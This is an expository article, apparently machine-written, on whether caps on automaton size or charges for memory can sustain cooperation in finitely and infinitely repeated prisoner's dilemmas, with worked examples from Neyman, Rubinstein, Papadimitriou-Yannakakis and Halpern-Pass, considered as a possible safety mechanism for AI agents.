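# Can Deliberately Imposed Computational Limits Sustain Cooperation Among AI Agents?

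## Repeated games, simple machines and what a computational limit is

Game theory usually assumes players who remember everything and can work out anything. Since the 1980s, one branch has studied players whose strategies must fit into a small memory, a short program or a fixed amount of computing time. Its best-known finding is that such limits can help the players by letting them sustain cooperation in some games where unlimited, self-interested players would betray each other in every round. If the same holds for AI agents acting for different owners, a developer or regulator could in principle limit their computation as a safety mechanism.

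Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the usual payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 per player, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

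### A known last round

Repeating the game may sustain cooperation, because each player can punish a defection in a later round. Whether it does depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that there will be exactly three rounds, and reason from the last round to the first. In round 3 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect and get 1, whatever has happened before. In round 2, each player expects 1 point from round 3 whatever they do now. Defecting therefore gives 5 + 1 instead of 3 + 1 if the other cooperates, and 1 + 1 instead of 0 + 1 if the other defects, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies in round 1, with 2 points to come instead of 1. Both players finish with 3 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have given them 9 each. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it leads to defection in every round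 for any known number of rounds.

The conclusion does not depend on what players would do after moves that nobody actually makes. If a pair of strategies produces any cooperation, there is a last round in which somebody cooperates. That player could instead defect in that round and every later one. It would gain in that round and lose nothing afterwards, since it was getting only 1 per round from then on anyway. So in every equilibrium of the game with a known horizon, both players defect in every round. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman contrasts this result with experiments, in which real players do cooperate to some extent.

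That mismatch has been known since the game was first played. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and they did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of the results, gave a computational limit as one explanation, namely that people cannot reason backwards through a game of a hundred moves.

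### An uncertain last round

If the game instead continues after each round with probability p, no round is certain to be the last. A player using the grim strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. If both players use it, each expects a total of 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, which is 3/(1 − p). A player who defects from the start against a grim opponent gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. At p = 1/2 the game lasts two rounds on average, so players without computational limits can cooperate in a game this short, even though they cannot in one that they know will last exactly a million rounds.

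With a lower p, the threat of punishment is too weak to support steady cooperation. Impatience has the same effect because it enters the calculation in the same way. Swistak (2025) notes in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that equilibria are inefficient when players heavily discount future payoffs.

Even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end, backward induction can still rule out cooperation by starting from a date by which the game must be over. This requires the date to be common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A theorem in *Cooperation in repeated games* shows that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible, even though the players nearly always know the number exactly. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, reached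 a similar result for players who each privately know a deadline, even when the situation comes arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the end.

Hiding the end date is therefore an alternative to limiting computation, and probably an easier one where it is feasible. Computational limits can help most when the players know when their dealings will end.

The folk theorem is the general result for games without a known end. Any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce is the outcome of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided it gives each player at least their security level. A player's security level is the payoff they can guarantee whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1, and an opponent who always defects can hold them to it. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic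 Theory*, describes the construction behind the theorem, in which the players follow a fixed cycle of moves and any departure triggers permanent defection.

Cooperation is only one of the equilibria the folk theorem allows. Permanent defection is another. In a third, both players cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds one defects while the other cooperates. The defector's payoff averages 4 per round and the other player's averages 1.5. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is an average of 1.

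A player's security level limits how severely others can punish it, and in some games that level depends on computation. Neyman's example is matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who picks heads or tails at random guarantees itself an average of 0, but a player whose moves the opponent can predict guarantees itself only −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, being predictable doesn't lower the security level, since constant defection guarantees 1 even against an opponent who predicts it perfectly.

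### Strategies as machines

Limiting a strategy requires a measure of its size, usually the number of states in the smallest finite automaton that can play it. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state. Each state specifies an action, and a transition rule determines the next state based on the current state and the opponent's move. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, credits the idea of measuring strategies this way to Robert Aumann, and the first two studies, done independently, to Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein.

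Always-defect has the simplest drawing, one circle marked D with an arrow that loops back to it whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-tat, which won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. It has two circles, C and D, and starts in C. From either circle, the opponent's cooperation leads to C and defection leads to D. The grim strategy has the same two circles and also starts in C, but no arrow leads from D back to C. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) describes a more forgiving machine, which punishes a defection for three rounds and then returns to cooperation. It needs four states, one to cooperate in and three to count the rounds of punishment.

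A machine needs states to count rounds, so a limit on states limits how far it can count. In the three-round game, the best reply to grim is to cooperate twice and defect in the last round, for 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. A machine needs three states to do that. Grim cooperates in every round, so the machine keeps getting the same input. If it were in the same state in rounds 1 and 2, it would still be there in round 3 and would cooperate again.

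If both players are capped at two states, the best a machine can do by defecting against grim is to cooperate once and then defect twice, which earns 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Two grim machines that cooperate throughout also earn 9 each. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation in all three rounds is an equilibrium, which it could not be without the cap. The same argument applies to N rounds and a cap of N − 1 states, because defecting one round early earns 5 + 1 over the last two rounds, compared with 3 + 3 for cooperating. These totals are equal, so a larger temptation to defect would require a tighter cap. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the general intuition that players without the memory to count to N cannot carry out the strategies on which backward induction relies. Neyman's 1985 theorem extends the result to far larger caps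 with a more elaborate construction.

A second measure of memory is recall, the number m of past rounds on which a strategy may depend. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^m possible histories of the last m rounds. An automaton with one state for each history can play any strategy of recall m, because after every round it can drop the oldest outcome and add the newest. A strategy of recall m therefore needs at most 4^m states, which is 4 for one round, 1,024 for five and a little over a million for ten. Many strategies need fewer, such as tit-for-tat, which has a recall of one round and needs only two states.

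A strategy played by a finite automaton cannot always be played with bounded recall. For example, an automaton with three states can punish the opponent's first defection with a single defection and ignore all later ones. No finite recall is enough for this strategy, because after a long run of mutual cooperation the player no longer remembers the first defection and can't tell whether it has already punished. Ben-Porath describes automata as more flexible, since they can retain an old fact that matters, while a player with bounded recall has only recent ones.

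Definitions of recall also vary, and the definition determines how much recall grim needs. If a player recalls only its opponent's moves, grim needs unlimited recall, because a single defection long ago still counts. If the player also recalls its own moves, as the figure of 4^m assumes, one round is enough, because the player can infer from its own defection in the last round that the punishment has already begun.

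### What a limit restricts, and how

Ordinary programs can do a good deal that finite automata cannot. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, give the example of a player who defects whenever the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. A few lines of code can implement this strategy, but no finite automaton can play it forever, because the tally can grow without bound. Some researchers therefore model players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and limit the program's size, storage or running time.

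These limits can differ greatly in how much they restrict a player. A program that counts to a million is short and stores a 20-bit number, while the equivalent automaton has a million states. So even a seemingly severe limit on program size may leave a player able to identify the last round.

Limits also differ in whether they are caps or charges. A cap is an upper bound on memory or computation, and a player can use anything within it without penalty. A charge reduces the player's payoff for each unit of memory or computation, with no bound on the total. Neyman's models use caps. Rubinstein's 1986 model uses a charge, which deducts a very small amount per round for each state in a player's machine, used or unused. The difference matters even when two grim machines play each other and neither ever enters its punishing state. A cap of two states lets each player keep that state without penalty,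 but a charge gives each player a reason to drop it, which removes the threat that made cooperation worthwhile.

All of these limits apply to carrying out a strategy. Finding a good strategy is a separate task and can be much harder. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) counts 2^(2^n − 1) strategies for each player in an n-round prisoner's dilemma, which is 128 for three rounds and a 308-digit number for ten.

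The search is sometimes manageable, though. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that finding the best automaton to play against given automata takes polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if the number of players is fixed. The problem is harder against general programs. Chen and colleagues proved that finding the best reply to a strategy that runs in polynomial time is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that have no known fast general method, although proposed answers are easy to check. Their proof uses an opponent that treats the player's first moves as a proposed solution to a logical puzzle and cooperates afterwards only if the solution is right. Running this opponent takes little computation, but working out how to earn its cooperation may take an enormous amount.

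Most of the automaton literature sets aside the difficulty of finding a strategy. Rubinstein excludes it outright, and Ben-Porath suggests reading the model as describing unbounded players who must act through bounded devices. On that reading, a cap on an agent does not limit whoever designs its strategy, so a small machine may execute a plan that a very large one worked out.

Using such limits as a safety mechanism raises three questions. The first is whether they produce cooperation among actual players as well as in theorems, since an equilibrium with cooperation usually exists alongside others without it. The second is whether anyone can impose a limit on an AI agent and check that it holds. The third is what happens when the agents' capacities become unequal. In the three-round game with two grim machines, a player who gains just one more state, for a total of three, can cooperate twice,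 defect in the last round and finish with 11 points to the other's 6.

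## Theorems on capped strategy size

In the three-round game, a cap of two states sustained cooperation because a machine that small could not wait until the last round to defect. The same reasoning gives an exact rule for longer games when the cap is smaller than the number of rounds. Larger caps require a different argument, in which the players fill so much of each other's memory that neither can count the rounds.

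### Caps smaller than the number of rounds

Against a constant cooperator, a machine with m states must return to an earlier state by round m + 1, and then repeats the same loop. If it has cooperated in every round up to that point, it will cooperate until the game ends. So if it ever defects, it first does so by round m.

Suppose both players use grim and the number of rounds, N, is 10. Each earns 30 by cooperating throughout. A player that defects gains 2 in that round and then loses 2 in every remaining round, so it does best to defect as late as its states allow.

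| States (m) | Latest first defection | Gain in that round | Loss in later rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Round 8 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| 9 | Round 9 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 10 | Round 10 | 2 | 0 | 32 |

A machine with ten states gains by defecting, one with nine breaks even, and one with eight loses 2 points. For other payoffs, let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. The latest possible defection gains T − R and then costs R − P in each of the N − m remaining rounds. Two grim machines are therefore in equilibrium if

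(N − m)(R − P) ≥ T − R, which means m ≤ N − (T − R)/(R − P).

With the standard payoffs, this gives m ≤ N − 1. If mutual defection paid 2 instead of 1, the punishment would reduce a defector's payoff by only 1 point per round, and the cap would have to be N − 2.

A cap can also be too tight to sustain cooperation. A machine with one state makes the same move in every round whatever its opponent does, so it cannot punish defection. If both players are limited to one state, defecting earns more whether the opponent always cooperates or always defects, so mutual defection is again the only equilibrium.

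The rule depends on grim's punishment being permanent. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give tit-for-tat as an equilibrium for any cap of at least two but fewer than N states. That is true if defecting on a cooperator earns 4, but it can fail at the standard payoff of 5. In a four-round game, a two-state machine that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 3 + 5 + 0 + 5 = 13 against tit-for-tat, one point more than it would earn by always cooperating. Tit-for-tat punishes the first defection for only one round, so it is cooperating again when the machine next defects.

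The rule also assumes that machines don't randomise during the game. Choosing a machine at random beforehand makes no difference, since the average payoff can't exceed 30 if no single machine earns more than 30. But a nine-state machine can average more than 30 if it cooperates in its first eight states, defects in the ninth, and tosses a coin in the eighth to decide whether to move on or stay. Over ten rounds against grim, it first defects in round 9 with probability 1/2, for a total of 30, and in round 10 with probability 1/4, for a total of 32. Otherwise it cooperates throughout and gets 30. Its average is 30.5, so the nine-state cap that works for deterministic machines is too loose if machines can toss coins during the game.

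### Filling the other player's memory

A machine with N or more states can give each of the N rounds its own state and defect in the last one. If the opponent's moves are predictable, N states are enough, however complicated those moves are. To prevent last-round defection, the opponent has to be unpredictable, so that the machine needs states to handle many different sequences of moves.

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that players can cooperate in this way under caps far larger than N. For any whole number k, if the game is long enough and both caps lie between N^(1/k) and N^k, there is an equilibrium in which average payoffs are within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. If 1,000 rounds were enough for k = 3, the caps could be anywhere from ten states to a billion, and each player would average at least 2.67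 points per round, compared with 3 for full cooperation. A larger k widens the range of caps and brings the payoff closer to 3, but it may require a longer game. The theorem guarantees only that some sufficient length exists for each k, so 1,000 rounds may be too few for this example.

The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a construction in 1994 that shows how the players fill up each other's memory. The University of Illinois slides outline it in four steps:

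1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a random sequence of moves, called its business card.
2. In the next d rounds, the players even out the differences in score that the cards produced.
3. The players cooperate for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Each player reads back both cards in combined form, and the players return to step 3.

If either player departs from this pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game.

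The combined card has a C wherever the two cards agree and a D wherever they differ. Both players therefore make the same moves while reading it back, and neither gains on the other. But a player can read back the combined card only if it still remembers the other's card. It gets no reminder during step 3, when the other player cooperates throughout.

Without step 2, each player would choose a card full of defections, which earns more than a random card in step 1. Playing the opposite of one's own card in step 2 can remove this advantage. Against a random card, a move and its later opposite earn an average total of 4.5 points, whether the original move was C or D. Players therefore have no reason to prefer any card and are willing to choose at random.

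Suppose the cards have ten moves, which gives 1,024 possible cards, and the players repeat a loop of 90 rounds of cooperation and 10 rounds of reading back. A machine with a separate state for each card in each round of the loop needs 102,400 states, or about 114,000 with the first two steps included. If the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the cap is 114,000, the machine has over eleven times as many states as there are rounds. It still cannot count the rounds to the end of the game, because a separate state for each card in every round would take about 10 million states.

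A player could free some states by abandoning some of the cards. To follow a single card through all 10,000 rounds with a state for each, it needs about 9,900 extra states, which it can get by abandoning 99 other cards. It then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the card it has prepared for and gaining 2 points by defecting in the last round. It has about a 1 in 10 chance of meeting an abandoned card, in which case it will probably fail the first reading and lose nearly 19,000 points over the rest of the game. This accounting ignores cleverer ways to save states, which a full proof has to rule out, but it shows that cheating is unattractive because the gain is only 2 points, while the loss from abandoning a card grows with the length of the game.

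The example also shows why cooperation is incomplete. On average, both players defect in half of the ten rounds of reading back, so those rounds average 2 points instead of 3, and the whole loop averages 2.9.

### How large the caps can be

A larger cap requires longer cards. Each extra move doubles the number of possible cards, so the number of states the players can fill grows exponentially with card length. But longer cards take more rounds to read back. To keep the average payoff within ε of 3, the players can spend only a fraction ε of each loop reading back, and the loop has to fit into the game. The cards can therefore be no longer than some fraction of N, so the players can fill only caps below some exponential function of N.

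According to Halpern, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that cooperation within ε of the full payoff is possible in sufficiently long games of N rounds if at least one player has fewer than 2^(cN) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)). For an average payoff of 2.9 (ε = 0.1), c is about 0.0076. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the result covers caps of up to about 6 × 10^22 states. In a game of 1,000 rounds, it covers caps only up to about 190, while two grim machines can sustain full cooperation with any cap from 2 to 999 on both players. The bound doesn't exceed the number of rounds until N is about 1,400. The constant c comes from one proof, and cooperation may be possible with caps well above the bound.

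Urbano and Hernandez (*Codification schemes and finite automata*, 2006) used information theory and coding theory to improve the bounds in Neyman's later work. Better bounds help because the early theorems concern what happens as games become very long, but many actual interactions are short.

The 1994 result also requires a cap on only one player. *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) extended this to two-player games in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger cap can be any size, but the smaller one must grow without limit as the game gets longer, and more slowly than any exponential function of N.

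Capping only one player's strategy size can be enough to sustain cooperation, as a ten-round game shows. Suppose player A has at most seven states and player B has no cap. Both play grim, except that B always defects in round 10, which is its best reply to A. A earns 27 by cooperating throughout. If A instead defects in round 7, the latest round in which it can start, it earns 18 + 5 + 3 = 26. Both players therefore cooperate for nine rounds, and B then defects against A in the tenth and earns 32. With an eighth state, A could defect in round 8 and earn 28, so these strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

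Cooperation disappears if both players have at least 2^(N−1) states. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed, as Halpern reports, that both then defect in every round of the only equilibrium. Before round t, an opponent may have played any of 2^(t−1) sequences of moves. A machine with a state for each of these in rounds 1 to N − 1 has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−2) = 2^(N−1) − 1 states. With one more state for defecting in the last round, it can carry out any strategy that ends in defection, so the cap rules out none of the strategies used in backward induction. Neyman gives a version for any game and any number of players, in which the equilibrium payoffs are the same as without caps if all the caps exceed a certain exponential function of N.

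A cap of 2^(N−1) states allows 512 states for ten rounds and about 6 × 10^29 for a hundred. A computer with b bits of memory can be in 2^b different states, so although the cap grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the corresponding memory grows only linearly. For a hundred rounds, it is 99 bits, or less than 13 bytes.

The caps that sustain cooperation are small. The 6 × 10^22 states for a game of 10,000 rounds amount to 76 bits of memory. The 1994 formula would cover an agent with one kilobyte of memory, at the same average payoff of 2.9, only if the game lasted about 1.1 million rounds. In the business-card example, an ordinary program could store the other player's ten-move card in 10 bits and the current round number in another 14, which is enough to determine exactly when to defect.

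The bounds in Neyman's 1985 paper are very tight as limits on ordinary software, although its abstract calls them "possibly very large". To rely on these theorems in a game of 10,000 rounds, a developer would have to let an agent carry only a few dozen bits from one round to the next, or limit the agent in some other way. According to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson extended Neyman's result to Turing machines of limited size in 1986.

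The players must also know the size of the caps so that they can choose cards long enough to fill the available memory. If one player secretly has more memory than the cards fill, it can count the rounds to the end. In *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, a set of slides on the 1994 paper, Yue and Mengrui call the paper's theorem fragile because a larger automaton can earn a higher payoff.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

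These theorems prove that cooperative equilibria exist, but they don't show that players will reach one. Always defecting is a one-state strategy, so every cap allows it, and the best reply to it is also to defect throughout. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium under any cap.

A cap doesn't guarantee fair outcomes either. Neyman found that in long games with a known end, subexponential caps produce the same set of equilibrium payoffs that the folk theorem gives for games without a known end. That set includes the unequal arrangement in which one player averages 4 points per round and the other 1.5. A cap makes these payoffs possible by making the last round harder to exploit, but the players still have to settle on one equilibrium.

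The severity of this problem depends on the strategy the players need to settle on. For example, a player in a ten-round game with a cap of nine states might be choosing between grim and always-defect. If the other player uses grim, grim earns 30 and always-defect earns 14. If the other player always defects, grim earns 9 and always-defect earns 10. Choosing grim risks 1 point for a possible gain of 16, so it is the better choice if the player thinks the chance that the other will use grim is more than 1 in 17. For N rounds, the chance has to exceed 1/(2N − 3), which falls as the game gets longer. Real players have many more strategies available, but a modest amount of trust may be enough when the cap is below the number of rounds.

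The business-card construction requires far more agreement. Both players must use the same card length, method of evening out scores and loop. If one expects cards of ten moves and the other expects eleven, each will soon treat the other's behaviour as a departure from the pattern and defect from then on. The theorems include no learning or negotiation by which players could agree on these details. A designer who controlled both agents could supply the details, but could also simply program the agents to cooperate. If the agents had different owners, someone would have to publish a standard that each owner had reason to follow.

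### Errors and randomness

All of these results assume that the players carry out their strategies without mistakes and observe each other's moves correctly. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that the complicated patterns used to exhaust a machine's memory are "highly non-robust" and will collapse if there is noise. The players punish any departure permanently, so a single wrong move is enough to end cooperation. If each player makes a mistake in one move out of 1,000, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average. The chance of no mistakes is about 14% over 1,000 rounds and about 2 in a billion over 10,000.

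Allowing some mistakes would also weaken the pattern. If the players accept a reading with one wrong move out of ten, a player can leave one move of the other's card out of its memory and guess it each time. It then has to distinguish only 512 cards instead of 1,024, which frees about half of its states for counting. Longer cards could use up those states, but they would take more rounds to read back and so lower the average payoff.

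Mor and Rosenschein instead propose a model in which players don't need to exhaust each other's memory, because counting takes time that a player could spend earning points. Their players use grim, however, so one mistake still ends cooperation permanently. Mor and Rosenschein also consider letting players leave a partner and find another. They write that this makes the game less vulnerable to noise, but leave the question for other work.

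Randomness inside the machines may undermine the larger constructions less than the simple cap of N − 1 states. Neyman writes that his equilibrium for finitely repeated games seems to survive when machines with the same number of states can randomise their actions or transitions during play, but he doesn't prove it there.

### Neyman's conjectures

Neyman's theorems cover two players in a long prisoner's dilemma. When the smaller cap is subexponential in the number of rounds, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the security level of 1 is close to the payoffs of some equilibrium, whatever the larger cap. Neither the theorems on cooperation nor those on its disappearance cover caps between the two exponential thresholds. For 10,000 rounds and an average payoff of 2.9, that range runs from about 6 × 10^22 states to a number of states with 3,010 digits.

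Neyman's four conjectures of 1997 matter mainly for other games, such as matching pennies, in which a player with few states may become predictable and so have a lower security level. The central conjecture is that an opponent without any limit needs roughly k log k rounds to predict the moves of a player with k states. In much longer games, the opponent could exploit the player as if it knew each move in advance, while in much shorter ones its advantage would disappear.

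Neyman and Okada proved the part about longer games in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (2000). Their result also settles a conjecture about players with bounded recall, because Neyman had already shown that the conjecture would follow from it. The conjecture is that an unlimited opponent can predict a player who remembers only the last m rounds once the number of rounds exceeds some exponential function of m.

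The part about shorter games was still a conjecture in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008), and no proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since. According to the paper, a proof would complete the description of equilibrium payoffs in long games where the smaller cap exceeds the number of rounds by some fixed percentage. The other two numbered conjectures would follow from it. One is that a player whose number of states is at least some fixed fraction of the number of rounds is safe from prediction even by an unlimited opponent. The other is that, in most two-player games, such a player can sustain all the folk theorem outcomes if its own cap is subexponential, however large the other player's cap is.

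Much less is known about games with three or more players. Neyman's theorems on cooperation in games of known length cover only two players, and with more it is harder to work out how severely the others can punish one of them. Several punishers may be able to punish more severely if they coordinate their random moves in a way the punished player cannot predict, and whether they can do so depends on the relative sizes of the players' machines.

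## Theorems on memory costs, program size and thinking time

Neyman's caps sustain cooperation because they leave players able to make a threat but unable to count the rounds and exploit the last one. Other kinds of limit may not have both effects. Lowering players' payoffs for using more memory can lead them to give up the threat, and a limit on program length or computing time may still let them count the rounds.

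### How a charge removes the threat

The penalty for each state of a player's machine in Rubinstein's infinitely repeated game is so small that a player always prefers the machine with the higher average payoff, and compares the number of states only when the payoffs are equal. Such a player would add a million states to raise the average payoff by a hundredth of a point, but would remove any state that doesn't raise it.

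Two grim machines therefore can't sustain cooperation, because each player would drop the punishing state its machine never enters. Two copies of tit-for-tat fail for the same reason, since they never enter the defecting state. More generally, if both players cooperate forever, the smallest machine that plays this way is always-cooperate, and the best reply to always-cooperate is to defect. Permanent cooperation is therefore not a solution, however small the fee per state, although the folk theorem allows it when states carry no fee.

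A threat can survive if the players also use the punishing state in ordinary play. Suppose player A's machine defects until B cooperates, then cooperates for one round and goes back to defecting. B's machine is the same except that it starts by cooperating. The players then take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round. A player that refuses to cooperate on its turn gets only 1 per round, because the other keeps defecting until it does. Each machine needs both of its states, so neither player can drop one to save memory.

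Rubinstein proved that the only solutions are permanent defection and rotations of this kind. The turns can be of unequal length, provided both players' average payoffs exceed 1. Players can't sustain a mostly cooperative cycle by mixing in rounds of mutual defection to keep their defecting states in use. A player would then have to punish by jumping to another point in the same cycle, and Rubinstein showed that some defection always leaves the defector better off in such an arrangement.

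Cooperation may fare better under evolution than this result suggests. van Veelen and García studied populations in which more complex strategies carry a larger payoff penalty, and found that always-defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But if the penalties are small enough, a population can leave full defection through a series of nearly neutral mutations.

### Displaying the threat at the start

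Rubinstein's result depends on letting players drop states during the game. If each player must instead keep the machine it started with, three states are enough for lasting cooperation under the standard payoffs. The machine defects for two rounds and cooperates from the third. If the opponent cooperates during the opening or defects after it, the machine starts over.

Two of these machines earn 1 in each of the first two rounds and 3 in every later round. A player who defects after the opening gains 2 points and then loses 4 over the next two rounds. A player without the defecting states can't get through the opening. If it always cooperates, for example, the other machine defects forever and the cooperator gets 0. Both players therefore need all three states at the start. After the second round they no longer need the two defecting states, so under Rubinstein's rule each would drop them,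 which would remove the threat of punishment. Whether Rubinstein's rule fits software agents depends on whether an owner can replace the program during the interaction.

Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein worked out the general case in 1988. As *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) describes it, the players begin with a long punishment phase, which signals strength, and then repeat a regular cycle. The payoffs they can reach lie on two lines. With the standard payoffs, one line runs from 1 each for mutual defection to 3 each for mutual cooperation. The other runs from 4 and 1 to 1 and 4, and the players reach it by taking turns exploiting each other.

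All other payoffs are impossible because players also save states by relying on each other's moves. If A makes the same move in two rounds of the cycle while B makes different ones, A can use one state for both rounds and let B's move determine what comes next. In equilibrium, then, whenever one player changes its move, the other must change too. This rules out the unequal arrangement with averages of 4 and 1.5 that the folk theorem allows, but other unequal outcomes remain possible, since a rotation can come close to a split of 4 to 1.

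Hernández and Solan changed two assumptions. They gave each state a real cost c, so a player's payoff is its average per round minus c times the number of states in its machine, and they let players choose their machines at random. As c approaches zero, the folk theorem holds again, so every feasible pair of payoffs above the players' security levels is the limit of equilibrium payoffs, and the total cost of the machines becomes negligible.

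Hernández and Solan's construction adds a long fixed sequence of moves between the opening punishment and the regular cycle. They compare the three phases to two strangers who meet, exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business. The machines reuse some of the small talk states in the regular cycle. A reused state has to accept two different moves from the opponent, because the opponent plays one during the small talk and may play another during the cycle. An opponent who knew which states were reused could make the more profitable move without being punished.

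Random choice hides the reused states. An opponent with a very large machine could still discover them, and would if states were almost free, as in the 1988 model, but a real cost makes the search unprofitable. The construction needs both the cost and the randomness. If the players can't choose their machines at random, a small real cost gives the same two lines as before.

This result adds less to the case for cooperation than the phrase "folk theorem" suggests. The 1988 model already allowed mutual cooperation, and Hernández and Solan mostly add other outcomes, including the split of 4 and 1.5.

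Abreu and Rubinstein objected that choosing at random is itself complex, so a limited player would avoid it. Hernández and Solan reply that the player who chooses the strategy may have no limits even if the agent carrying it out does. They give the example of a company that trains a salesperson, who will meet buyers trained by other companies in ways the first company can't know.

If randomising reduces an agent's payoff, there may be no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors in which a deterministic strategy reduces a player's payoff by 1 and a randomised one reduces it by 2. A player who randomises can always save a point by switching to whichever single move does best against the opponent. But no pair of single moves is stable either, because at least one player could do better by changing.

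### A charge that makes counting unprofitable

Penalizing players for using memory can make cooperation possible in a game with a known number of rounds. Halpern and Pass showed that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of such a game if the penalty is large enough and the game is long enough. The penalty can't make cooperation newly possible in an infinitely repeated game, because players with unlimited computation can already cooperate there.

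In their model, a program that uses any memory loses at least α points for it, and a program without memory loses none. Before each round, each player receives the opponent's previous move as a signal. Tit-for-tat repeats that signal, so it needs no memory. Players also discount the future, so a point in round m is worth δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1.

The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. That gains 2 points, worth 2δ^N in a game of N rounds, but the player has to keep track of the round number and so pay for memory. For N > 2, two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium if

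α ≥ 2δ^N.

Programs without memory can't do better either. Until such a program defects, it receives the same signal before every round after the first, that its opponent has just cooperated. So if it might defect in the last round, it is at least as likely to have defected earlier, when tit-for-tat could still retaliate. Halpern and Pass make retaliation severe by setting the payoff for mutual defection at −3 and for cooperating with a defector at −5. Defecting in one round gains 2 points but loses at least 6 in the next. The standard payoffs give the same gain from defecting in the last round but punish earlier defection less severely.

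For δ = 0.99, the charge must be at least 1.81 points in a game of 10 rounds, 0.73 in a game of 100 and 0.013 in a game of 500. A charge of 0.01 is enough in games of 528 rounds or more. Any positive charge exceeds the gain from counting if the game is long enough.

This depends on when the charge for memory applies. The gain from defecting comes at the end of the game and is heavily discounted, while the charge is not. If the charge applied only after the last round, it would be discounted just as heavily and would have to be 2 points however long the game was. A fixed charge below 2 points is also never enough without discounting, but Halpern and Pass note that their argument still works then if the charge grows without bound as the game gets longer.

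A charge based on the actual price of computation would also weaken as that price fell. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) defines a robust equilibrium as one that stays approximately stable when the players upgrade to faster computers. For tit-for-tat with δ = 0.99, each halving of the charge adds about 69 rounds to the shortest game in which the charge is sufficient. A designer who wanted a lasting effect would have to base the charge on what the agents can gain from defecting, not on hardware costs.

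Halpern and Pass point out that any pair of strategies a program can carry out becomes an equilibrium if the charge on every alternative is high enough. Their explanation of cooperation is more informative because it needs only a modest charge on one identifiable resource. They also suggest a test in which players are shown how many rounds remain. If the players' behaviour changes, remembering the round number was probably a burden for them. The same display would defeat a memory charge intended to promote cooperation, since players would no longer need to remember the count.

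### What each model counts as memory

Rubinstein's charge removes the threat of punishment but Halpern and Pass's does not, mainly because the two models measure tit-for-tat differently. In Rubinstein's model, a machine needs a second state to be able to retaliate, and that state adds to the charge but goes unused when both players cooperate. In Halpern and Pass's model, the signal determines the move, so the ability to retaliate adds nothing to the charge.

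Measuring complexity differently reverses each result. If Halpern and Pass also penalized responding to the opponent's last move, always-cooperate would earn as much against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does and incur a smaller penalty, so two players using tit-for-tat would no longer be in equilibrium. If Rubinstein's players received the last move as a signal that didn't add to their complexity, tit-for-tat would be no more complex than always-cooperate. Neither player would then have a reason to drop its threat to retaliate, and permanent cooperation would be an equilibrium of the infinite game. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their result allows further penalties on randomness or computation only if programs as simple as tit-for-tat incur no penalty.

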